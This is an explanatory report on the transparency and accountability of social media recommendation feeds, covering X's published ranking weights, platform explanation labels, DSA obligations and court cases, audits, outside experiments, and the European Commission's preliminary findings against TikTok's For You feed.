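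The real weights and working ranker fill one of the most important gaps in the 2025 release. With the weights, researchers can repeat the calculation for posts A and B and see what X rewards. With the ranker, they can also add or remove actions from an invented user's history and see how the predictions change, which nobody could do with code alone. But to explain a real person's feed, they would still need that person's history and the candidate posts X had gathered.

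Researcher Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers X's newer code less transparent than one might assume. He says earlier versions directly revealed certain preferences, including one for Musk's own posts, whereas a transformer now selects the posts. If the new system had such a preference, it could be hidden among the model's learned numbers, and finding it would take experiments rather than reading the code.

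### "Because you watched"

Many users have seen short explanations for recommendations, such as Netflix's "because you watched" a certain film. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then executives at the company, explained in 2015 that one algorithm computed a list of similar videos for each title, and that this list was the same for everyone. Other algorithms then chose which lists to show a person as rows and which videos from each list to include. The label was true, because the row did come from that film's list, but it did not explain why Netflix had chosen that film out of everything the person had watched, or why a particular video came first.

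When a recommendation depends on several films, a platform can look for the most influential one with a deletion test like those described earlier. The platform removes the films from the user's history one at a time and checks how far the recommendation's score falls each time.

Suppose a comedy scores 0.70, and removing either of two similar comedies from the viewing history lowers its score only to 0.68. Each seems to have an influence of 0.02, but removing both lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.40. If the feed's label shows only the film with the most individual influence, it might show a third film and leave out both comedies.

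Social media platforms often explain a recommendation by choosing from a short list of standard reasons. When TikTok introduced its explanations in 2022, the reasons included the user's past interactions and a video's popularity in the region. Sepehr Mousavi, Krishna Gummadi and Savvas Zannettou (2024) tested the explanations with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled, and found them generic and sometimes inconsistent with what the accounts had done.

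Athanasios Andreou and colleagues (2018) found similar faults in Facebook's explanations of advertisements. The explanations were often incomplete because Facebook typically revealed only one of the characteristics an advertiser had used, usually the most common one. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive characteristic could hide this by adding a very common one.

### Whether these explanations inform or persuade

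Researchers long judged explanations by whether they made people accept a recommendation. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl asked 78 users of a film website how likely they would be to see a film given one of 21 explanations. A simple chart of how similar users had rated the film was the most convincing, but the study did not test whether people persuaded by the chart enjoyed the film.

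Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney (2005) devised a better test. People rated a book after seeing only an explanation of why the system recommended it, then rated it again after looking at information about the book. If an explanation informs people well, the two ratings should be close. A chart of similar users' ratings led people to overestimate books. Explanations that listed important words from the book's description, or the books in the person's own history that had most influenced the recommendation, gave a more accurate impression. This is encouraging for "because you watched" explanations, as long as the platform names a film that influenced the recommendation. The study was small, though, and participants gave their second ratings without reading the books.

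People are poor judges of whether an explanation informs them. In experiments with films and cameras, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff (2012) found that personalised explanations satisfied people more but did not help them judge the items better, and could make them worse at it. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) used a nutrition app to test explanations that sounded like reasons but contained no information. People trusted the recommendations about as much as with real explanations.

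These studies concern products that people choose deliberately. In a feed, people can judge a short video by watching it for a few seconds, so they need less persuasion to try it. They may have more use for an explanation of how to get fewer videos of the same kind, but these experiments did not measure that.

A platform could give a more honest reason using its own scoring formula. In the earlier example, replies contributed 0.50 of the 0.58 positive points for post B, so the platform could say, "We ranked this post highly mainly because we think you might reply to it." That would accurately describe the last step of the calculation, though not how the platform predicted a reply. Users who dislike arguments could then reply to fewer provocative posts or ask for a feed that gives replies less weight. "Because you follow similar accounts" might also be true, but it would hide the company's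 decision to reward replies.

X says it wants people to be able to answer for themselves why they see particular content (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). However, the tool it introduced in August 2026 mainly serves people who post. Those who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts in ways that might limit their visibility. The file could have helped Danny Mekić discover that X had restricted his account, but it does not explain to viewers why a post is at the top of their feed.

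*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, an independent feed for the social network Bluesky that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced in September 2026. MySky lets users see how it chooses posts and change the result, so they can also check its explanations. If the feed attributes a post to their interest in politics, they can turn politics down and see whether similar posts disappear.

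## What do platforms disclose about their feeds, and can it be checked?

EU law requires platforms to describe how their feeds rank posts, and the largest must also offer a feed that does not use profiling. Outsiders can check whether that feed exists and works, but they can rarely check whether the description is complete. Users can seldom predict which of two posts will come first, even from an accurate description.

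### What the law requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, including the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that micro and small companies are exempt.

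If a platform offers several ranking options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranking appears, so putting it only in the account settings is not enough.

Article 38 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. These services must offer at least one option that does not use profiling for each of their recommender systems. This option could be a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, or of videos popular in the user's country. Under Article 37, these services must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.

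None of these articles gives users a right to know why a particular post appeared. They also do not expressly require platforms to publish numbers, so a platform can discuss the importance of likes and replies without revealing how much each one counts.

### What Facebook and TikTok disclose

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The system follows the usual stages of a feed, and a lightweight model selects about 500 posts for the final ranking. Meta lists "some of the significant predictions and input signals". One prediction is whether the user will scroll past a post, and its signals include how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days.

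Another signal on the list is "An embedding to represent the viewer", from which users learn only that Facebook has a list of numbers about them.

TikTok gave a shorter account of its For You feed in a June 2024 version. The stages are much the same, and the system replaces some videos that are too similar. TikTok's "non-exhaustive list" of signals includes the user's region, language, operating system and recent interactions.

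| | Facebook Feed | TikTok For You |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can predict | A hidden post will not return. The "Following" option shows the newest posts first, without recommended content. | Videos from accounts aged under 16 will not appear. Videos with the same sound will seldom follow each other. |
| What a reader cannot predict | Which of two friends' posts will come first | Which of two videos will come first |

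People can make the most useful predictions about a feed from its fixed rules and options. Meta's long list of signals helps much less because it often omits whether a signal makes an outcome more or less likely. For example, Meta uses the number of comments on a post to help predict whether a user will scroll past it, but does not explain whether more comments raise or lower that likelihood.

The missing weights matter even more. In the earlier example, changing the weight of a reply reversed the order of posts A and B, but "We consider how likely you are to like, reply to or report a post" would accurately describe both feeds. Neither company gives its weights in these documents, although X has published its own.

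TikTok has said a little more elsewhere about the relative importance of its factors. TikTok (2023) groups them into user interactions, video information, and device and account settings. Marketing-Interactive quotes the company as saying that the settings "receive lower weight" because users do not actively express them as preferences. In 2020 TikTok also said that finishing a longer video counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. These statements give an order of importance and a reason for it, as Article 27 requires. A reader could predict that watching cooking videos to the end will affect the feed more than changing the phone's language, but not by how much.

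Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it was releasing categories covering the "vast majority" of the signals it used to rank posts from a user's network on Facebook. It also published how often it tended to use those signals. But a signal can be used in every calculation and still have little effect on the ranking, and nobody outside Meta can check how many signals are missing.

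### How the official auditors tested feed settings

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Both followed a general assurance standard with methods from financial auditing: inspecting documents and samples of code, interviewing staff, and watching or repeating procedures. These methods suit a system that stays the same until someone changes it, such as one for approving payments, but a feed's model may keep changing as it learns from new data.

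The auditors tested users' control over their feeds in different ways:

| Platform | What the auditors reported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | They compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the options had an influence. | How large the influence was |
| Facebook and Instagram | They found that the control was available and easily accessible. | Whether using it changed the feed |
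| TikTok | They could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the audit period. | Sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system |

Where KPMG acknowledged such limits, it gave TikTok negative conclusions, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues question how the other auditors could be so confident. Auditors who admit such limits may make their clients look worse, but four reports from two firms are too few to establish a pattern. The study covered only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

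Auditors who rely on a platform's own information can repeat its mistakes. Solarova and colleagues cite a test of TikTok's explanations in which the label "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34 per cent of videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only whether videos had explanations would have missed these false labels.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which automated accounts behave like different kinds of user for days or weeks and record what the platform shows them. In their example, accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 have the same interests and watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors then count the advertisements related to those interests. If the platform does not show significantly fewer of them to the minors' accounts than to the adults', Solarova and colleagues would conclude that it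 profiles minors for advertising. This conclusion is too strong, because a small test can miss a real difference, and a platform can match advertisements to the video being watched without profiling the viewer.

The method seems better suited to Article 38. Auditors could create two accounts that follow the same people, have one watch cooking videos and the other football, and then select the option without profiling on both. They would compare the first 50 posts:

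overlap = posts that appear in both feeds / 50

They would also need pairs of accounts with identical histories, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. Suppose these pairs share 45 of 50 posts on average. If the cooking and football accounts share 44, there is little sign of profiling. If they share only 20, the supposedly unprofiled feed probably still uses their viewing histories.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding, that scripted accounts do not behave like real people, and that other researchers have had trouble replicating the results. Automated accounts also cannot assess a company's staffing or security, so they would only supplement the existing audits.

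### Whether the buttons work

Researchers have tested some controls without the platforms' help. In 2022 Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a comparison group, nothing at all. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones:

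| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos the comparison group saw, people whose extension sent "Not interested" would have seen about 89. YouTube replied that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. That is a fair objection to part of the measure, because someone who rejects one war video may still want to see others.

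Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result with automated accounts in a study first released in 2023. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the home page. The methods had little effect on the recommendations beside a video as it played. In a survey of American adults, 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

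Part of the difference probably comes from how the accounts behaved. The automated accounts had a single interest and repeatedly pressed the same button, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching related videos. The studies also measured similarity differently. TikTok writes that it will "limit" content of a type that a user marks "Not interested", which could mean a reduction of 11 per cent or 88 per cent.

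### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling in 2025, but users had trouble finding them, and the profiled feed returned when someone reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was about to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October.

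On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Users have to take an active step to choose a feed without profiling, so moving to another part of the app cannot count as a decision to undo that choice. Making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and conflicts with Article 25, which bans manipulative design. The court said that an option that does not persist "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA", as quoted in Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*.

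The court gave Meta two weeks to keep users' choice in place when they changed sections or restarted the app. Meta also had to make the option directly accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels video sections of both services, and on Instagram's home page on Android. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, the court of appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch voters did not get the new controls in time. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

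In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders. Meta had by then withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, and planned to contest that finding in full proceedings instead. The judges therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. They doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

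Bits of Freedom argued that the small arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that users could switch feeds. The judges disagreed because they considered the arrow a common symbol for a menu. They did not rule on the group's complaint that the feeds without profiling lacked essential functions, because it had not attached a claim to that complaint. A platform could therefore comply with these orders and still make the alternative feed less attractive.

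Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (26 August 2026) reports that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders and that its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court is still pending.

Checking this took months, even though the orders concerned visible features. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and about 4 per cent of users still had the old interface two months later. At that rate, a tester with ten randomly chosen accounts has a 66 per cent chance of missing the old interface (0.96¹⁰), and needs 74 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Meta also regularly showed different versions to different groups, so when testers could not find the option, they did not know whether they were seeing an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order.

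The case also raises doubts about the first audits. EY had found Facebook's control "directly and easily accessible" for a period ending in June 2024, but the court found in 2025 that it was not. The interface may have changed in between. However, the EY finding that Solarova and colleagues quote is about whether users could select an option, not whether the app would remember their choice.

The changes apply only to Dutch users. According to Fabbri, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) by July 2026. In August 2025, it invited bids for research on topics including how often people use such options. Persistent settings may have little effect on what most people see if few choose a feed without profiling.

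### The Shein and AliExpress cases

The European Commission has pursued feed transparency mainly in cases against online shops. It asked the clothing retailer Shein about its recommender systems in June 2024 and again in February 2025, according to its *Commission requests information from Shein on illegal products and its recommender system* (2025). A year later it opened formal proceedings, which also cover illegal products and addictive design. Its *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Shein must disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems and offer an easily accessible option without profiling for each one. Opening proceedings does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

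AliExpress settled the same issue by making commitments. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists two about recommendations. The company will give registered and unregistered users a "user-friendly option" for controlling personalisation in each recommender system. It will also explain in plain language how it recommends products, including on the search results page. The commitments last five years, an independent trustee reports on them to the Commission, and breaking any of them counts as a breach of the DSA.

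Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that a "user-friendly option" sets no measurable goal, and argues that AliExpress should disclose every category of input data and its weight. The first criticism is persuasive because the published commitments are less specific than the Dutch court's rule. The court named the screens on which the option had to appear and required the user's choice to persist after a restart, so anyone with the app could test both requirements.

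In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the fine was for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, including the way the company's recommender system helped to spread them. The fine was not for failing to explain its recommendations. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate in a statement reported by Fortune (2026).

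### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China introduced similar duties before the DSA applied. Under rules in force since 1 March 2022, services that use recommendation algorithms must clearly tell users so and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and must stop recommendations immediately when a user switches them off. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags a service uses to describe them.

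The Chinese rules go further than Article 27 on individual explanations. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and accept responsibility. The text does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so it is unclear whether someone could use this duty to learn why a video appeared in their feed.

Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms, including some from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined the system that year and found that companies had to give the regulator much more information than the short public descriptions contained. The filing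 includes a self-assessment that the public cannot read. Since the same rules require services to promote "mainstream" values, the registry can help the state influence feeds as well as check them.

Major Chinese apps have added off switches, but there is little public evidence of how many people use them or whether they stop all profiling. In November 2024 the Chinese authorities began a campaign against several algorithmic practices, including feeds that trap people in narrow interests, which suggests that the 2022 rules had not solved the problem. The following year Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published an explanation of its ranking. According to the explanation, Douyin multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by that reaction's value, the same basic formula X uses. Douyin did not disclose the values.

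Companies have a financial reason not to promote a switch that turns off personalized recommendations. In an experiment with 555,800 Alibaba customers, Tianshu Sun and colleagues removed personal data from the recommendations shown to some of them, and clicks and purchases fell sharply. A regulator that checks only whether a switch exists may therefore find one that few people notice.

### What outsiders can verify

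How much outsiders can check depends on the claim:

| Claim | Possible test from outside | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Users can choose a feed without profiling, and the choice lasts | Select it, restart the app and repeat on many accounts | That people outside the sample have the same version |
| The alternative feed does not use profiling | Compare accounts with different histories | That no small or rare effects remain |
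| A certain signal affects the feed | Change only that signal and compare the results | That a weak signal has the effect the platform describes |
| The published list contains all the main signals | Look for a strong signal that is missing | That the list is complete |
| One signal counts for more than another for the stated reason | Compare their effects on the feed | The exact weights and the company's real reason |

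Strong effects are much easier to detect than weak ones. Suppose liking cooking videos raises their share of a feed from 10 to 20 per cent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 videos from each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the share rises only to 11 per cent, they would need about 15,000 videos per group. They would need even more if the videos came from a few accounts, because recommendations to the same account are related.

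An outside test can also show that a platform's description of its feed is false, but it can't show that the description is complete. Researchers who find that an unlisted signal strongly affects a feed have good evidence that the platform's list is incomplete. If they find no such signal, they may not have tested the right one. Checking the list properly requires access to the system the platform is running, including its weights, and a record of when those weights change.

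Platforms could make their disclosures easier to check by stating measurable effects. TikTok could say, for instance, that marking ten cooking videos "Not interested" will at least halve the share of cooking videos in a typical feed for the next week. Researchers could test that with ordinary accounts, without TikTok having to publish its model's weights.

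## Can a platform be held accountable for a feed that outsiders cannot explain?

A regulator can hold a platform to account for the effects of its feed without knowing why any particular post appeared. It must show what the feed does, identify a duty the company has breached, and have the power to impose a penalty. In November 2026 the European Commission took this approach to TikTok's For You feed, though it has not yet reached a final decision. Individual users are in a weaker position, because they see only their own feeds and cannot demand the platform's internal records.

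### How opacity gets in the way

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It usually has three stages:

1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, and explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the actor.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

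Publishing information covers at most the first stage of accountability. When X releases its ranking code, anyone can read it, but the release does not oblige the company to answer questions. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, although they can be informal and another body may impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still expose a failure for parliament to act on. Researchers who study feeds have a similar role.

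At the first stage, the main problem is that the platform alone holds much of the evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had made design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Only TikTok had the data to compare the control group with other users, a comparison that could show how much the changes reduced such exposure, though not whether they would have saved him.

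This gives companies an advantage in public debate too. In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) point out that platforms refuse access to the data needed for independent studies and then cite the lack of such studies as evidence that they do no harm.

At the second stage, the forum has trouble tracing harm to a design choice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The weights, the learned predictions, the available videos and the user's own habits all affect what a feed shows, so a company asked about one of them can blame another.

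The same mixture of causes makes it harder to judge how far the platform is responsible. Engineers decided to count viewing time, but the model learned what keeps a particular person watching, other people made the videos, and the user watched them. Suppose sad videos make up 5 per cent of most feeds but 40 per cent for users who linger on them, because the platform treats viewing time as a sign of interest. If the user didn't linger, or the platform didn't count viewing time, the share would stay at 5 per cent. There is no single correct way to divide the extra 35 percentage points between the user and the platform, just as there was none for the slur and the user reports in the moderation example.

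But a forum does not have to work out how much each cause contributed. The company controls only one of the two, so the forum can ask whether the company knew about the effect and what it did to reduce it.

### Does accountability require an explanation?

Many proposals for regulating platforms assume that a platform can be held accountable only if outsiders can explain its decisions. Rieder and Hofmann mention Germany's State Media Treaty, which requires platforms to disclose their criteria for ranking and recommending content, and a similar bill in the United States. The argument is strongest for decisions about individuals. The CJEU accepted a version of this argument when it held that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to contest it. The argument is less convincing for feeds, where the harm may come from hundreds of recommendations, none of which would be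 worth contesting by itself.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) list ten limitations of transparency and argue that seeing inside a system is not enough to govern it. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and a company can hide an important document among thousands of trivial ones. Even with all the code and training data, an observer would have only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, even its engineers could not say precisely where the error arose.

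Ananny and Crawford accept that investigators sometimes need to see code, but argue that this is never sufficient. They say investigators should also study the people, data and institutions around it. This is good advice on where to look, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a regulator needs before it can act.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, agree that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. They propose that organisations design their systems to prove that they made every decision under the same rules, which they call procedural regularity. One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

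1. Before making any decisions, the company computes a short code c = H(rule, r), where r is a secret random number. H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and it is also practically impossible to find a different rule that gives the same code.
2. The company publishes c but keeps the rule and r secret.
3. If a dispute arises, it gives the rule and r to a court, which computes the code again. If the result matches c, the company has not changed the rule in the meantime.

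Another tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that an output came from the rule it committed to, without revealing that rule. Kroll and colleagues apply such methods to the American diversity visa lottery, where applicants have an interest in knowing that officials drew the winners fairly.

A commitment would stop a platform from showing an auditor one model and using another. It would not by itself expose the disguised models that fooled LIME and SHAP, because each was a single model that treated real cases and test cases differently. A platform that constantly retrains its model would also need a new commitment for each version, though computing one takes little computation.

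Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. TikTok could prove that it applied the same formula to every user, and the formula might still fill a depressed teenager's feed with sad videos.

Rieder and Hofmann want regulators and researchers to be able to observe platforms continuously. They argue that occasional inspections are a poor fit for feeds because the systems change all the time and their effects depend on how people use them. They give the example of German petrol stations, which must report their prices in real time to a unit of the competition authority, and apps then show those prices to drivers. This works without anyone explaining how each station sets its prices. Similarly, continuous data from a platform could show which kinds of post are spreading and among whom.

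They add that observers who want to understand a platform don't need to separate all the causes at first. That is reasonable for researchers, but a regulator that wants to fine a company must eventually connect the harm to something the company did or failed to do.

Continuous observation seems the best starting point for feeds, since the main concern is a pattern across many posts and users. Cryptographic commitments could make the platform's records more trustworthy. Explanations are still useful for individual complaints and for working out what to fix.

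### What outsiders have shown without seeing the model

Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used automated accounts to run 323 experiments on TikTok before and just after the 2024 US presidential election. They set up the accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, had them watch either Republican or Democratic videos, and recorded the recommendations that followed. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Those trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations that matched their party than those trained on Democratic videos.

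The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for the popularity of the videos and their creators. But they could not tell whether it came from a choice by TikTok, from how real users had responded to similar videos, or from something else. They also could not learn from scripted accounts what actual voters saw or whether it affected them.

In October 2025 Amnesty International published a smaller test that is closer to the Commission's case. Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds in France and watched the sad videos that TikTok recommended. Within 20 minutes, videos about mental health almost filled all three feeds, and within 45 minutes two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. The test shows that a feed can narrow very quickly, but it cannot show how many teenagers experience this, because it used only three accounts, run by people looking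 for the problem.

Researchers can answer that question better with data donated by real users. Rieder and Hofmann describe a German project from 2017 in which 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google results for the names of parties and candidates. More recently, researchers have asked people to request their viewing histories from TikTok and pass them on. Using histories from 347 people, Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the first 1,000 videos TikTok showed a user reflected its predictions about that user's interests.

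Volunteers who share their TikTok histories may differ from other users. The histories also contain only the videos TikTok showed the volunteers, so researchers can't see which ones it considered and rejected.

Some tools change the feed as well as recording it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. The extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved them up or down. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people used it for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this with about three years of change in the American population.

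Because the study randomly assigned users to different versions of the feed, it is good evidence that feed order can affect attitudes. But the researchers changed the order themselves, so the study does not show how much hostility X's own algorithm adds. It also covered only people using X in a desktop browser, and was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Experiments run with a platform's cooperation can be much larger. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

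In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Meta had temporarily changed its standard algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore compared with an altered feed rather than Facebook's ordinary one. The results may be right for those months, but they are weaker evidence of how the feed works at other times. Researchers who see only the comparison a platform has chosen may not notice that the platform has changed one side of it, which is a practical reason to observe feeds continuously.

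The experiment on X published in *Nature* in 2026 could be done without X's cooperation, because X already offers both an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two for seven weeks in 2023. They found the shift towards conservative priorities described earlier, but no significant effect on people's party allegiance or hostility towards the other side. Because they compared entire feeds, they could not determine which part of the algorithm caused the shift. X has since replaced that algorithm.

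So outsiders can establish both that a feed produces a pattern and that such a pattern affects people. They have much more difficulty showing which design choice produced it. For that, someone has to change one setting for a random group of users and compare the results:

effect of the setting = average exposure with it − average exposure without it

Platforms routinely run such tests, and TikTok's control group was part of one. A regulator could therefore learn more from the results of a company's experiments than from its source code. The researchers who most need those results usually cannot get them.

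### Risk assessment under Articles 34 and 35

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk. Article 35 requires them to mitigate the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

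These articles make the platform produce the account that Bovens's first stage requires. The Commission also does not have to prove that a feed injured a particular person, because a company breaks the law by failing to assess a foreseeable risk properly.

The weakness is that companies write their own assessments. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's report for 2025. A "rabbit hole" is a feed that becomes narrower, and sometimes more extreme, as the system responds to what a user watches. TikTok calls the result "Concentrated Content" and accepts in its report that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

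TikTok did not rate this risk separately, however, but gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers risks such as excessive use and social comparison. It rated the severity as medium-high and the probability as "likely", which made the overall risk medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. The report contains little information about what users saw after they watched a first video on a sensitive theme, so Isola finds it difficult to reconstruct how TikTok arrived at the ratings.

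TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that can become a problem when repeated. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. Its evidence for the lower rating is the removal of videos that broke TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals does not show whether it works. Isola adds that for tools users operate themselves, the report measures how many people use them instead of what the tools achieve.

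A better measure would have to include a topic's total share of the feed as well as the number of videos on it shown in a row. Suppose 30 of every 100 videos in a feed are about weight loss. A rule against showing two of them in a row could put about two other videos between each pair, and the user would still see all 30. TikTok would need to report both figures and compare users who had the safeguard with similar users who did not.

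### The Commission's findings on TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had breached both duties. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about mental health struggles or body image. Martin reports that officials told journalists they knew of no other regulator that had brought such a case against this kind of feed.

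The Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm could lead users into rabbit holes. TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but investigators concluded that the company had not analysed them properly.

They also considered the existing safeguards ineffective. In their view, dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over people's choice to see less of something. For example, if watching weight-loss videos adds 0.30 to the scores of similar videos and clicking "not interested" subtracts 0.10, those videos will still rank higher than they would for someone who had done neither.

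The Commission chose to investigate videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules. Officials mentioned trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos may look harmless one at a time. This made the case a clear test of the feed, because TikTok could not solve the problem by deleting the videos.

Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data as evidence, and studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One official told journalists that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This partly supports Rieder and Hofmann's position, but the Commission combined outside observation with internal documents that most researchers could not have obtained.

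Officials would not describe their testing methods in detail because they feared that platforms would game the tests. TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply to it, but independent researchers cannot repeat the tests. Experts can judge whether a series of videos is likely to harm viewers without being able to measure its actual effect on them. The Commission's claim that TikTok failed to assess the risk is therefore easier to defend than any claim about how much harm the feed caused.

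TikTok rejected the findings. A spokesperson said that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture, and that TikTok gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. If this is true, TikTok could prove it by publishing the results of its own experiments, showing how much dispersion and the "not interested" button reduce exposure, and for how long.

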